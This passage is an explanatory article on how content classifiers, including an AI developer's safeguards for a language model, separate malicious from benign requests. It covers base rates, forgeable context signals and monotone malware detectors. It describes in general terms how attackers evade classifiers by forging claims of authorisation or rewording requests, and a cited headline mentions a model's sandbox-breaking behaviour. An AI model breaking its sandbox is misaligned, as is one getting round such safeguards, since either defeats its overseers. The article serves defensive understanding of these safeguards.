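# Using context to tell benign from malicious requests: which signals help content classifiers and which can be forged

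## How a content classifier decides, and why a trigger word is not enough

A content classifier is an automated system that scores a request, a reply or a file and then allows it, blocks it or reroutes it. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Network administrators use a similar tool, the intrusion detection system, to pick attacks out of ordinary traffic. Companies that sell large language models now run classifiers to stop people from using the models for break-ins or weapons work. All of these systems have trouble because attackers and legitimate users need many of the same words. A filter that flags "exploit" will catch people who write exploits, but also people who patch them, teach courses on them or report on them in the press.

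A trigger token is a word, string or code fragment that raises the classifier's score by itself. Context is everything else the classifier can consider: the neighbouring words, the file type, the origin of the code, who is asking and what that person asked before. How well a classifier can perform depends on how clearly context separates attackers from everyone else and how easily attackers can forge it.

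### From score to decision

The classifier gives its input a numerical score that rises with the apparent likelihood of malice. It flags requests that score at or above a threshold set by the operator and lets the rest through. The input can be the text of a single message, or it can include the reply as the model writes it, the conversation so far, or the model's internal activations, which are the numbers its network computes while processing text.

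The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, describes a two-stage classifier. A probe checks the activations of all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a language model. The second classifier uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second classifier on a collection of harmful exchanges about hacking, then added imitations of the evasions it was most concerned about and attacks that its automated testers had generated.

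A flagged request can go to a weaker model instead of being refused. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice of the switch. Developers using the API got a refusal with a stated category by default, but could opt in to the fallback. Later versions kept this arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5.

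### One request, two senders

The request "Go through this codebase and list the vulnerabilities an attacker could use" could come from a maintainer preparing a release or from a thief who has copied the same code from a company's server and is planning a break-in. Reading the request more closely will not help a classifier tell them apart, because the wording is identical. Security people call such work dual use. Anthropic explains the term with nearly the same example in a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards: defenders should be able to scan their own code for flaws, but the same scan can be the first step of an attack.

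The same problem occurs in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components could come from a pharmacologist or from someone who wants to poison a person.

Sometimes a trigger misfires on a request with no dual use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after Fable 5's launch, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model. Anthropic fixed that error within days. Such errors are embarrassing but tractable, since the text alone is enough to show that the question is harmless. The codebase request is harder to classify, and most of what follows concerns that kind of request.

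### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Four terms help describe how well a classifier separates malicious requests from benign ones. A false positive is a benign request that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious requests that the classifier flags. The base rate is the share of all requests that are malicious.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are malicious, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A classifier that relies on a trigger word catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign requests, or 9,999.

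| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 requests the classifier flags are malicious, a precision of about 0.94%, even though its recall is 95% and its error rate on benign traffic is 1%. For every attacker it stops, it interferes with about 105 people who meant no harm.

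This result is surprising because of a mistake known in computer security as the base-rate fallacy. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the false-positive rate as the probability that a non-intrusion sets off an alert. People easily confuse this with the probability that an alert is false. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 1%, but more than 99% of alerts are false. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate along with a high detection rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) returned to the problem because, in Erbacher's view, the field still had no clear idea how low that rate had to be. In the running example, cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises precision only to 8.7%. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could flag no more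 than about one benign request in 10,500.

A classifier can have high recall on a test set and still have poor precision. When Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards over 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build working attacks on a browser engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of them, a recall of over 99%, after an average of 27 turns. This result doesn't measure precision, because the test contains no innocent requests that the classifiers could flag by mistake.

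In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, put the share of use that fell back to the weaker model at about 5%. He urged Anthropic to reduce it to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, as in the example, a classifier that flagged 5% of everything would have a precision of at most 0.2%, even if it caught every attacker.

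Anthropic defines false positives differently, which matters when reading any published figure. The company counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside the scope the company has set for it. If a licensed penetration tester (someone a company pays to break into its own systems) asks Fable 5 for an exploit and is blocked, Anthropic therefore counts the block as correct. Under the definition above, which goes by malice, the same block is a false positive. Both methods are defensible, since Anthropic's measures whether the classifier works as its designers intended and the other measures how often the design blocks honest users.

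### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, takes its simplest form when one writes probabilities as odds. The prior odds of malice are the number of malicious requests against the number of benign ones before the classifier has looked at anything. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in malicious requests than in benign ones. Multiplying gives the posterior odds:

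posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of signal 1 × ratio of signal 2 × …

In the running example the prior odds are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The trigger appears in 95% of malicious requests and 1% of benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 95. The posterior odds are 95 to 9,999 (the two numbers in the table's "Flagged" column), or about 1 to 105.

A likelihood ratio of 95 is strong evidence by most standards, and would be good for a medical test. It is not enough here only because malicious requests are so rare. For a flagged request to be as likely malicious as not, the rest of the evidence has to contribute a further ratio of about 105. Two more signals with a ratio of 10 each would nearly do that, bringing precision to 49%.

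A signal with a ratio above 1 is incriminating and raises the score, while one with a ratio below 1 is exculpatory and lowers it. If half of benign requests carry some mark of ordinary work and only a tenth of malicious ones do, the ratio is 0.2. Finding that mark on a flagged request then lowers the odds of malice from 1:105 to about 1:526.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each class. Among malicious requests, the presence of one signal must not change the chance of the other, and the same must hold among benign requests. The signals will still be correlated across all traffic, since both tend to accompany malice. Naive Bayes classifiers assume independence within each class. *Understanding Modern Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017) describes one such classifier, an anomaly detector by Valdes and colleagues that treats its signals as completely independent.

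Real signals are rarely independent. Two pieces of hacking jargon tend to appear together in both an attacker's request and a lecturer's slides, so the second adds little information once the first has been seen. In the extreme case, the second of the two extra signals duplicates the first. Multiplying as if they were independent still gives a precision of 49%, but the true precision is 8.7%. The correct ratio for each new signal is how much more often it appears in malicious requests than in benign ones, counting only requests that already show the earlier signals. A modern classifier learns these overlaps from examples instead of multiplying ratios explicitly, but it still gains no more from ten signals that duplicate each other than from one.

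### Moving the line and seeing better

An operator who wants fewer false positives can raise the threshold. This always reduces them, but it usually lowers recall too, because some malicious requests score no higher than the benign ones the operator wants to release. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. In the running example, a stricter threshold might cut the benign flags from 9,999 to 1,000 and the attackers caught from 95 to 60. Precision would rise to 5.7%, but 40 attackers would get through instead of 5.

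The alternative is to give the classifier more information, which replaces the curve with a better one. Suppose all 95 of the malicious requests that the trigger caught also show a second signal, but only one in ten of the wrongly flagged benign requests does. Flagging only requests that show both leaves the same 1,000 false positives and still catches all 95 malicious requests. A real signal would miss a few. But more information need not reduce recall, because a classifier that ignored the new signal would do exactly as well as before, so one that makes the best use of it cannot do worse. This assumes that the signal stays as reliable as it was when the engineers measured it, and an attacker who can forge the signal has every reason to make it less reliable.

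Retraining on the same inputs belongs with the second approach, since it uses more of the information already in the text. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt benign uses in detail, retrained it, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The company says the new version is better at detecting the subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions. It also checked that the classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research, which matters because a laxer threshold could also have reduced the number of flags. Retraining can stop a classifier from flagging "What is protein?", but it can't help distinguish the maintainer from the thief, because their requests match word for word.

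The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Flagging a request makes sense when the odds that it is malicious exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a miss. At odds of 1 to 105, flagging on the example's trigger is justified if letting one attacker through does more than 105 times the harm of inconveniencing one honest user. Almost anyone would accept that trade-off for a question that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it is much less obvious for one that might help someone deface a website. Rerouting requests to a weaker model strengthens the case for flagging, because an honest user who gets a somewhat weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets no answer. Mowshowitz defends Fable 5's fallbacks on similar grounds, arguing that the realistic alternative to sometimes getting the weaker model was having only the weaker model.

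### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic's July 2026 scheme for Fable 5 shows how one developer turned these considerations into rules. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system, assessing industrial control systems | Block for the general public |
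| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The top and bottom rows share almost all their vocabulary. Debugging is benign unless the program is malware. Studying ransomware is benign but improving it is prohibited, even though the two requests may well contain the same code. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evasion, but bans them because they help attackers far more than defenders. In Bayesian terms, the company considered the harm of missing a malicious request as well as the odds that a request is malicious, and decided that no ordinary context could lower those odds enough to allow these tasks.

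The codebase request had no fixed place in the table. Anthropic counted it as low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaws, and as high-risk if only Fable 5 could. Nobody can tell which applies from the request alone, because it depends on which bugs the code contains. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, allows searching for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access but blocks it in compiled programs. A classifier can at least observe whether a request involves source code or a compiled program.

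Anthropic sets its blocking threshold low enough to stop some requests that are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. These requests form the safety margin, which sits between the requests Anthropic wants to stop and those it is happy to serve. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a request must look "very clearly safe" to get through, and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin makes ordinary scoring errors less likely to let harmful requests through. It also limits deliberate attacks, because someone who tricks the classifier into slightly misjudging a request reaches only the margin, where the answers are of little use to an attacker. But it also blocks honest users, whose complaints led to a series of retunings during 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)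 covered one of them in September.

For high-risk dual use, Anthropic states that the request cannot show whether the work is legitimate. Penetration testers break into systems, raise their privileges and write exploits because their job is to imitate attackers. The legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and an attacker can falsely claim to have a signed contract with the client. Anthropic blocked the whole category for the general public until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

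## What makes a signal forgeable

A signal is forgeable if an attacker can easily produce or remove it without giving up the attack. A claim to have a signed contract is extremely easy to forge, because a thief can type it in a few seconds, just as a penetration tester can, and the attack still works just as well. A large software company's digital signature on a program is much harder to forge, because the thief would have to steal the company's secret key or trick someone into signing the program.

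How much money or effort is enough to deter forgery depends on what the attack is worth to the attacker. The operator of a classifier also has to compare that burden with the burden on honest users who show the same signal, since a requirement that is hard for everyone to meet drives away honest users along with attackers. *Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) uses hiring to show how the two burdens must differ.

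An employer can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. Education separates more productive workers from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive workers less. In Spence's example, the less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and the more productive ones are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a required level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get the required education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education cost both groups y, the requirement would have to be both above 1 and below 1, so no requirement could separate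 them.

The same reasoning applies to a signal that gets a request past a classifier. The signal separates honest users from attackers if obtaining it takes less effort and money than access is worth to honest users, but more than the attack is worth to attackers. The operator's problem is harder than the employer's because both of Spence's groups gain the same amount by qualifying, whereas a ransomware gang may gain far more from a working exploit than a tester gains from finishing a job early. The gap between what the signal takes from attackers and what it takes from honest users therefore has to be larger. Spence used the term "indices" for attributes that nobody can alter at will, such as age. A text prompt contains almost none, because the sender chooses every word.

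The best signals are by-products of honest work. A maintainer with years of public contributions to a project can show them with no extra work, while an impostor has to build that record from scratch. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about automated decisions in general. A feature that people can manipulate can still be sensible to use, as long as the people who can manipulate it are the ones the decision-maker wants to let in.

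### What forgery does to the running example

The trigger in the running example flags 95 of the 100 malicious requests, along with 9,999 benign ones. Suppose the operator finds an exculpatory signal that appears in 90% of the flagged benign requests and 10% of the flagged malicious ones, and clears every request that carries it. On average, 85.5 malicious requests and about 1,000 benign ones stay blocked. Precision rises from 0.94% to 7.9% and recall falls from 95% to 85.5%, a trade most operators would gladly accept.

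Then attackers learn about the signal and begin to forge it, while honest users carry on as before.

| Use of the signal | Malicious requests blocked | Benign requests blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ignores it | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 95% |
| 10% of flagged attackers show it | 85.5 | 1,000 | 7.9% | 85.5% |
| 50% of flagged attackers show it | 47.5 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 47.5% |
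| 90% of flagged attackers show it | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% | 9.5% |

Once 90% of attackers show the signal, it appears equally often in both groups. Its likelihood ratio has risen from 1/9 to 1, so it carries no information, and the classifier is in effect clearing 90% of flags at random. Precision has returned to its original level, but recall has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

The operator could easily miss this. The number of blocked requests drops only from about 1,085 to 1,009, honest users complain no more than before, and the attackers who got through have no reason to complain.

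Whether the signal is worth using depends, like the threshold, on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a wrongful block. Clearing requests that carry the signal spares about 8,999 honest users, whatever the attackers do. It also lets through 9.5 extra attackers before they learn to forge the signal (one for every 947 honest users spared) and 85.5 afterwards (one for every 105). For an operator who thinks one missed attack does as much harm as 500 wrongful blocks, the signal is worth using only until attackers learn to forge it.

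### Classification as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) is an early formal treatment of this problem, with spam as the test case. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, and the spammer knows exactly how it works. Taking logarithms turns the filter's multiplication of likelihood ratios into addition, so each change to a message lowers the score by a fixed amount. Each change also has a fixed cost to the spammer. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth. A spammer won't, for instance, edit a message so heavily that it stops selling the product.

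In this model, a signal is more attractive to forge the more it lowers the log odds of malice per dollar spent. The exculpatory signal in the running example divides the odds of malice by 9, which lowers the natural log odds by about 2.2. If a request sits 2 units above the threshold on that scale and getting through is worth $10,000 to the attacker, forging this signal is profitable at any price below $10,000. A weaker signal that only halves the odds lowers the log odds by 0.7, so the attacker would have to forge three of them and pay for each. Signals that a classifier weights more heavily therefore need to be more expensive to fake.

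*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar game to people who are not criminals. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to choose its pupils. Parents who find out can buy books that nobody reads. In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and another called Contestant can then alter the input to win acceptance. Contestant's payoff is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it makes a change that turns rejection into acceptance if the change itself reduces that payoff by less than 2.

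Jury does best by choosing its rule with that response in mind. If families will buy up to 50 books to get a child admitted, a school that wants children from homes with 100 books should require 150. It will then admit the right children, but families who already had 100 books must buy another 50. Honest users must likewise do more whenever an operator raises its requirements to keep ahead of forgers.

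Keeping the rule secret is not a dependable alternative. As Hardt and colleagues point out, details leak, and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. Secrecy can still make it harder to find out what works. Microsoft runs many of its antivirus models on its own servers, so attackers can test a new program against them only where the company can watch.

A classifier can lose nearly all its value if its designers ignore how people will change their inputs to get the result they want. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced an experimental setting of Hardt and colleagues in which a classifier was right 81% of the time on unaltered data. Once people could change their inputs, accuracy fell to about 54%, on data where guessing gets 50%. Training a classifier with correct information about how hard the inputs were to change brought accuracy back to about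 80%. Operators who face real attackers know this difficulty only roughly, but that may be enough. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* reports a field experiment in Kenya in which decision rules that accounted for the difficulty of manipulation did substantially better than standard machine learning.

A simpler precaution is to trust manipulable signals less from the start. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) shows that a decision-maker should respond less strongly to such data than the observed statistics alone would suggest, because strong responses encourage manipulation. In the running example, the operator would treat the exculpatory signal as weaker evidence than its measured ratio of 1/9 suggests, even before seeing any forgery.

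### Adding signals and removing them

Attackers add signals that look benign and remove ones that look malicious. Adding is usually easier, because a malicious program still works after its author pastes in code from a harmless one, but may break if something is taken out. Ransomware has to read and rewrite most of the files on a disk, so its author can't remove that behaviour. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message that links to malware, which is useless to the spammer without the link.

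Other incriminating signals are easy to remove because the attack doesn't depend on them. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) sorted the features of Windows programs by whether an attacker could easily add them, remove them, or both. Attackers can easily move to a new internet address or edit the information in a file's header, so the team dropped both kinds of feature. They kept library imports and file accesses, which attackers can easily add but not easily remove, and signatures from trusted companies, which attackers can easily remove but not easily add. In total, they kept 8 of 13 feature categories.

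The team had to rewrite some features before they were safe to use. Malware authors often hide a program's contents with tools called packers. Switching packers is easy, and it removes one signal while adding another. The team therefore replaced the separate features for each packer with a single feature for whether a program uses any packer. An author who already uses a packer presumably needs it and would have difficulty going without.

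### A definition of robustness

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turned this kind of sorting into a theory. They start with M, the set of changes that an attacker can make to a program. If those changes can turn program P into program P′, they write P ≤ P′. A function φ converts each program into a list of numerical features, and a classifier f converts the features into a score. The detector flags the program if the score reaches a threshold τ. It is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′,

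f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

This means nothing in M can turn a flagged program into a cleared one. The definition puts no limit on how many changes the attacker makes. Image recognition researchers usually assume the changes are small, because a person might notice large ones, but the victim of a malicious program never looks at its bytes.

A designer can satisfy the definition with any classifier if it uses only features that are hard for attackers to change. Gimenez and colleagues dismiss this option for malware because attackers can alter almost any feature at least a little. The alternative is to use features that attackers can only increase and combine them with a monotone classifier, meaning one whose score never falls when features grow or new ones appear. If an attacker turns P into P′, every feature of P′ is at least as large as it was in P, so the score of P′ is at least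 as high. If P reached the threshold, P′ therefore does too.

A monotone classifier gives no such guarantee if the attacker can lower its feature values. EMBER, a widely used set of malware features, records each byte's share of a program's readable text, and an attacker can reduce any byte's share by adding text made of other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight automated attacks on detectors that used EMBER. Monotone decision trees withstood all eight on 73.5% of the malware samples, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees.

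The team also proves the converse, that one can rewrite every robust detector as a monotone one by processing the features in the right way. One can see why by treating the detector's own verdict as a new feature, with 1 for flagged and 0 for cleared. If the detector is robust, an attacker can never change that feature from 1 to 0, and the rule "flag if the feature is 1" is monotone.

This means that a designer who wants the guarantee can consider only monotone classifiers without missing any robust detector, provided that the search for features is wide enough. It doesn't show how to find a robust detector, because the construction starts with one. Suppose attackers can replace one system call with an equivalent one. They can lower the count of either call, but not the combined count, so the combined count is a safe feature. Gimenez and colleagues built a neural network that learns such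 combinations from examples of attacks. It withstood the attacks on 96.0% of samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and was also slightly better at detecting undisguised malware.

### What the guarantee costs

A monotone classifier has to ignore any evidence of innocence that attackers can add. In the running example, it could not use the forgeable signal, so recall would stay at 95% whatever the attackers did, but 9,999 honest users would stay blocked. More generally, if a benign item has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone classifier cannot flag the malicious item without also flagging the benign one.

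Incer and colleagues compared their monotone classifier with an ordinary one on more than a million programs. The ordinary classifier used all the available features and detected 74.6% of malware on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone classifier used a reduced set of features and detected 61.9%, with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. Some of the loss of about 13 percentage points must come from the removed features, and the comparison does not separate that from the effect of monotonicity itself.

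Running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one flagged it recovered most of the loss. With thresholds adjusted to keep false positives at about 1%, the pair detected 73% of malware. The monotone classifier caught 56% of malware, and no easy change could hide those programs from it. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so an attacker who made the effort could disguise those programs and evade detection.

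Microsoft deployed monotone models alongside its ordinary ones in late 2018, citing this research. The monotone models caught less malware overall, but they caught attacks that other models missed because of harmless-looking features. One of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. This is good evidence that real attackers were adding harmless-looking signals to their malware and that these signals helped it evade detection.

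A small drop in a classifier's test score can matter a lot in use. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) tested monotone networks at the security company Kaspersky on logs of what programs did while running. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, fell from 0.999998 to 0.994. The chance of ranking such a pair the wrong way round therefore rose from about 2 in a million to about 6,200 in a million. Where attacks are rare, errors of that size can produce a lot of false positives.

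The monotone networks did have one clear advantage, because their scores can only rise as the log grows. Kaspersky wants to stop a program as soon as its score gets too high, but an ordinary model's score jumps up and down. When the team judged each program by its highest score at any point in the log, the ordinary model did barely better than chance, at 0.51. The monotone networks' results stayed the same, since their highest score is always the final one.

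#### Cheaper monotone detectors

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) make the most serious attempt to reduce this downside. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, trained detectors on apps from 2021, and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They scored the detectors on 30 months of later apps, about a tenth of which were malware. Their simulated attackers hid malware by adding up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. The table gives each detector's F1, a combination of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when both are high.

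| Detector | Monotone | No attack | Attacker stops once the app gets through | Attacker continues until the app also avoids human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | No | 38.1 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| MonoGBT (decision trees, after Incer and colleagues) | Yes | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| MalSets' design without the monotone last layer | No | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets (Herzog and colleagues) | Yes | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

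MalSets does as well as ordinary decision trees when nobody is attacking, and its performance doesn't drop under attack. It relies on max-pooling. An ordinary neural network represents each feature of an app as a list of numbers and adds the lists together, so negative numbers from benign code can cancel positive numbers from malicious code, and many small contributions can add up. Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each position, so adding code can never lower a number. The part of the network that processes individual features therefore needs no constraint, and only the last layer, which turns the combined list into a score, has to be monotone.

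Monotone designs lose more F1 when they constrain more of the model. MonoGBT loses 37.2% of the F1 of its ordinary counterpart, a neural network with non-negative weights throughout loses 64.9%, and MalSets loses 20.2%. Max-pooling only partly explains why MalSets loses less. When Herzog and colleagues replaced it with addition and kept the last layer monotone, F1 fell by 2.1 points. It fell by 3.4 points when they limited MalSets to a fixed list of 10,000 features. With that list, 32% of the malware had no visible features beyond those in a single benign app, compared with 3% when the detector could read every feature.

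The case for MalSets depends on how often attackers disguise their apps. Without attacks, the version with an unconstrained last layer is almost 10 points better than MalSets. It is only 1.7 points worse against the attackers who stop early, although that result depends on human analysts labelling some of the disguised apps for the detector to learn from. When the training data contained no disguised apps, the strongest attack got about 96% of the detected malware past the unconstrained version. All these results cover only attackers who add features. Defending against attackers who remove malicious features without breaking the program remains an open problem.

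#### Weaker guarantees

Some designers accept a weaker guarantee so they can keep more of the evidence. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to withstand a limited number of insertions and deletions in a PDF's structure. Using formal verification, they proved that an average of 92.27% of malicious test files could not evade the network through any change within those limits. Attackers who ignored the limits could still succeed, but they needed up to 21 times as many modifications as they did against other models.

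The network was 99.74% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 0.56%. Reported rates for the best ordinary PDF classifiers are below 0.1%. If malicious files were as rare as malicious requests in the running example, and both kinds of classifier caught every attack, precision would be under 2% for the network and at least 9% for the best ordinary classifiers.

Features that are hard but not impossible to forge can be more useful in practice than a proof of robustness. Gimenez and colleagues had dismissed relying on such features, but doing so gave them a compromise. They picked 40 features by hand that are difficult to change for an attacker without the malware's source code. Monotone decision trees with these features withstood every attack, but the area under the ROC curve was only 76.2%. An ordinary random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) reached 94.6% and withstood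 the attacks on 98.5% of samples. The team considers this the best trade-off in its first round of tests.

### From programs to sentences

The request "Write a ransomware recovery plan" contains every word of "Write ransomware," in the same order. A monotone classifier that treats words as features must score the longer request at least as high, so if it blocks the request for ransomware, it also blocks the request for a recovery plan. Added words can change what the other words in a sentence mean, whereas malicious code is still there after more code is added to the program.

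*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) tests monotone classifiers on programs and email. The email filter adds up a weight for each word it recognises and flags the message if the total reaches a threshold. Forbidding negative weights makes the filter monotone, so a spammer gains nothing by padding a message with innocent words. But the constraint lowered accuracy even without an attack, from 96.5% to 82.6% on one collection of emails and from 99.7% to 93.6% on another. On programs, similar constraints lowered accuracy by between 4 and 5 points. Most of the loss on email was in recall, but precision also fell. In the second collection, the share of flagged messages that were legitimate rose from 0.1% to 3.8%.

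Monotonicity also protects text classifiers less than malware classifiers. A malware author has to deliver a working program, while a spammer, as Fleshman and colleagues note, has more freedom over what goes into a message. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can likewise reword the request to remove an incriminating term without changing its meaning. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this because it only guards against additions.

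This is compatible with the theory of Gimenez and colleagues, because their definition does not require a classifier to be monotone in words. Applied to requests, the definition would cover only changes that keep the attack intact, such as adding a sentence about working in disaster recovery while still asking for ransomware. It would not cover adding "recovery plan", because the sender then gets a recovery plan. A robust classifier may lower its score when the added words change what the sender would receive, but not when they only make the same request seem more respectable.

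Such a classifier needs features that describe the likely answer, for example whether it would include working ransomware. Judging that requires a model that understands language. The model will sometimes be wrong, and attackers can search for its mistakes, so in practice nobody can offer the kind of proof that exists for programs.

The way Incer and colleagues handled signatures suggests that evidence about the sender should lower the score only if it is hard to forge. Their classifier records a 1 when a program lacks a given trusted company's signature and a 0 when it has it. An attacker can remove a signature, which can only raise the score, but cannot easily add one. Honest companies therefore benefit from their signatures, and the classifier remains monotone with respect to changes an attacker can easily make. By the same rule, an identity check might lower a request's score, but an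 unsupported claim to have a contract should not.

The rule depends on judging correctly which signals are hard to forge. Microsoft reports that criminals have impersonated real businesses to obtain code-signing certificates, and that LockerGoga, a strain of ransomware used against industrial companies, carried a valid signature. Incer and colleagues required more than a valid certificate. They accepted only signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in their data, and then checked the list by hand. That test would exclude a newly invented company, but not an attacker who had stolen an accepted signer's key. Forgery also gets cheaper once specialists offer it, and Microsoft notes that criminals already sell antivirus evasion as a service. The relevant cost is then the specialist's price, which may be much lower than the cost of working out the forgery alone.

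A strict version of the rule also disadvantages honest people who have no evidence to offer. For example, a student with a new account and a practice server at home has no employer to confirm the work and no track record, so nothing about the student could lower the request's score.

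## Corroborating words and surrounding text

A classifier can use the words around a trigger token without knowing anything about the sender, so this evidence is available even when the sender is a student with a new account and no employer. The simplest method is a rule that looks for a corroborating token, a second word or string that makes a malicious reading of the trigger more likely.

### Rules with supporting keywords

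Data-loss-prevention filters, which try to keep confidential records from leaving a company, often work this way, as do secret scanners, which look for passwords in code. The trigger is usually a pattern of digits. Sixteen digits in an email may be a customer's credit card number, or just an order number or a tracking code.

Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* divides a rule in Purview, the company's data-protection software, into four parts. The primary element is the trigger, such as nine digits that could be a US Social Security number. The supporting element is corroborating text, such as the phrase "Social Security Number" or a date of birth. The proximity is the maximum number of characters allowed between the two, and the confidence level reflects how much supporting evidence Purview found. Purview applies the proximity limit strictly, so in Microsoft's example of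 a 250-character window, a name that begins inside the window but ends outside it doesn't count.

Microsoft's *Credit card number* rule, for example, first looks for 14 to 19 digits in the format of a card brand. It then applies the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit from the right, adds up all the resulting digits and requires the total to be a multiple of 10. Card issuers choose the last digit so that the number passes, whereas a random number passes one time in ten, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 10. Finally, the rule searches within 300 characters for an expiry date or a keyword such as "card number" or "security code". The match gets a confidence value of 85 (high, in Microsoft's terms) if the rule finds one and 65 (low) if it doesn't. These values represent levels of evidence, so 85 does not mean that 85% of such matches are real cards.

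The same rule ignores card numbers that banks reserve for testing. Nobody can usefully forge this exculpatory signal, because a thief who changed a stolen number into a test number would no longer have the stolen number.

Google Cloud's *Customizing match likelihood* describes a similar mechanism that uses "hotwords" as corroborating tokens. A number formatted like a medical record number counts as a "possible" match by itself and as "very likely" if "MRN" or "medical" appears in the ten characters before it. Hotwords can also lower the score. In Google's example, Social Security numbers in a column headed "Fake Social Security Number" become "very unlikely" and drop out of the results. Lowering the score is reasonable when a company scans its own test data, because the staff who wrote the heading had no reason to mislead the filter. The heading would be poor evidence from someone who wanted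 to hide real numbers, because they could easily type it themselves.

The right distance depends on how often the keyword turns up by chance. Microsoft's list for credit cards includes ordinary words such as "transaction" and "discover". Suppose such a word occurs at random about once every 3,000 characters. A window of 300 characters on each side of the number will then contain it about 18% of the time, and a window of 50 characters on each side only about 3%. A narrow window gives a higher likelihood ratio but misses keywords further away, such as one in the heading of a long list.

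Repetition can partly replace a missing keyword. Microsoft recommends using high-confidence patterns with low counts (about five to ten matches) and low-confidence patterns with counts of 20 or more. On average, only two of 20 random numbers pass the Luhn check, so a file with 20 passing numbers and few failures is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the numbers in a file usually have a common origin. Mobile phone serial numbers carry the same kind of check digit, so a stock list of 200 phones contains 200 numbers that pass, and those after the first few add almost no new evidence.

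### What a second token adds, and what happens when attackers omit it

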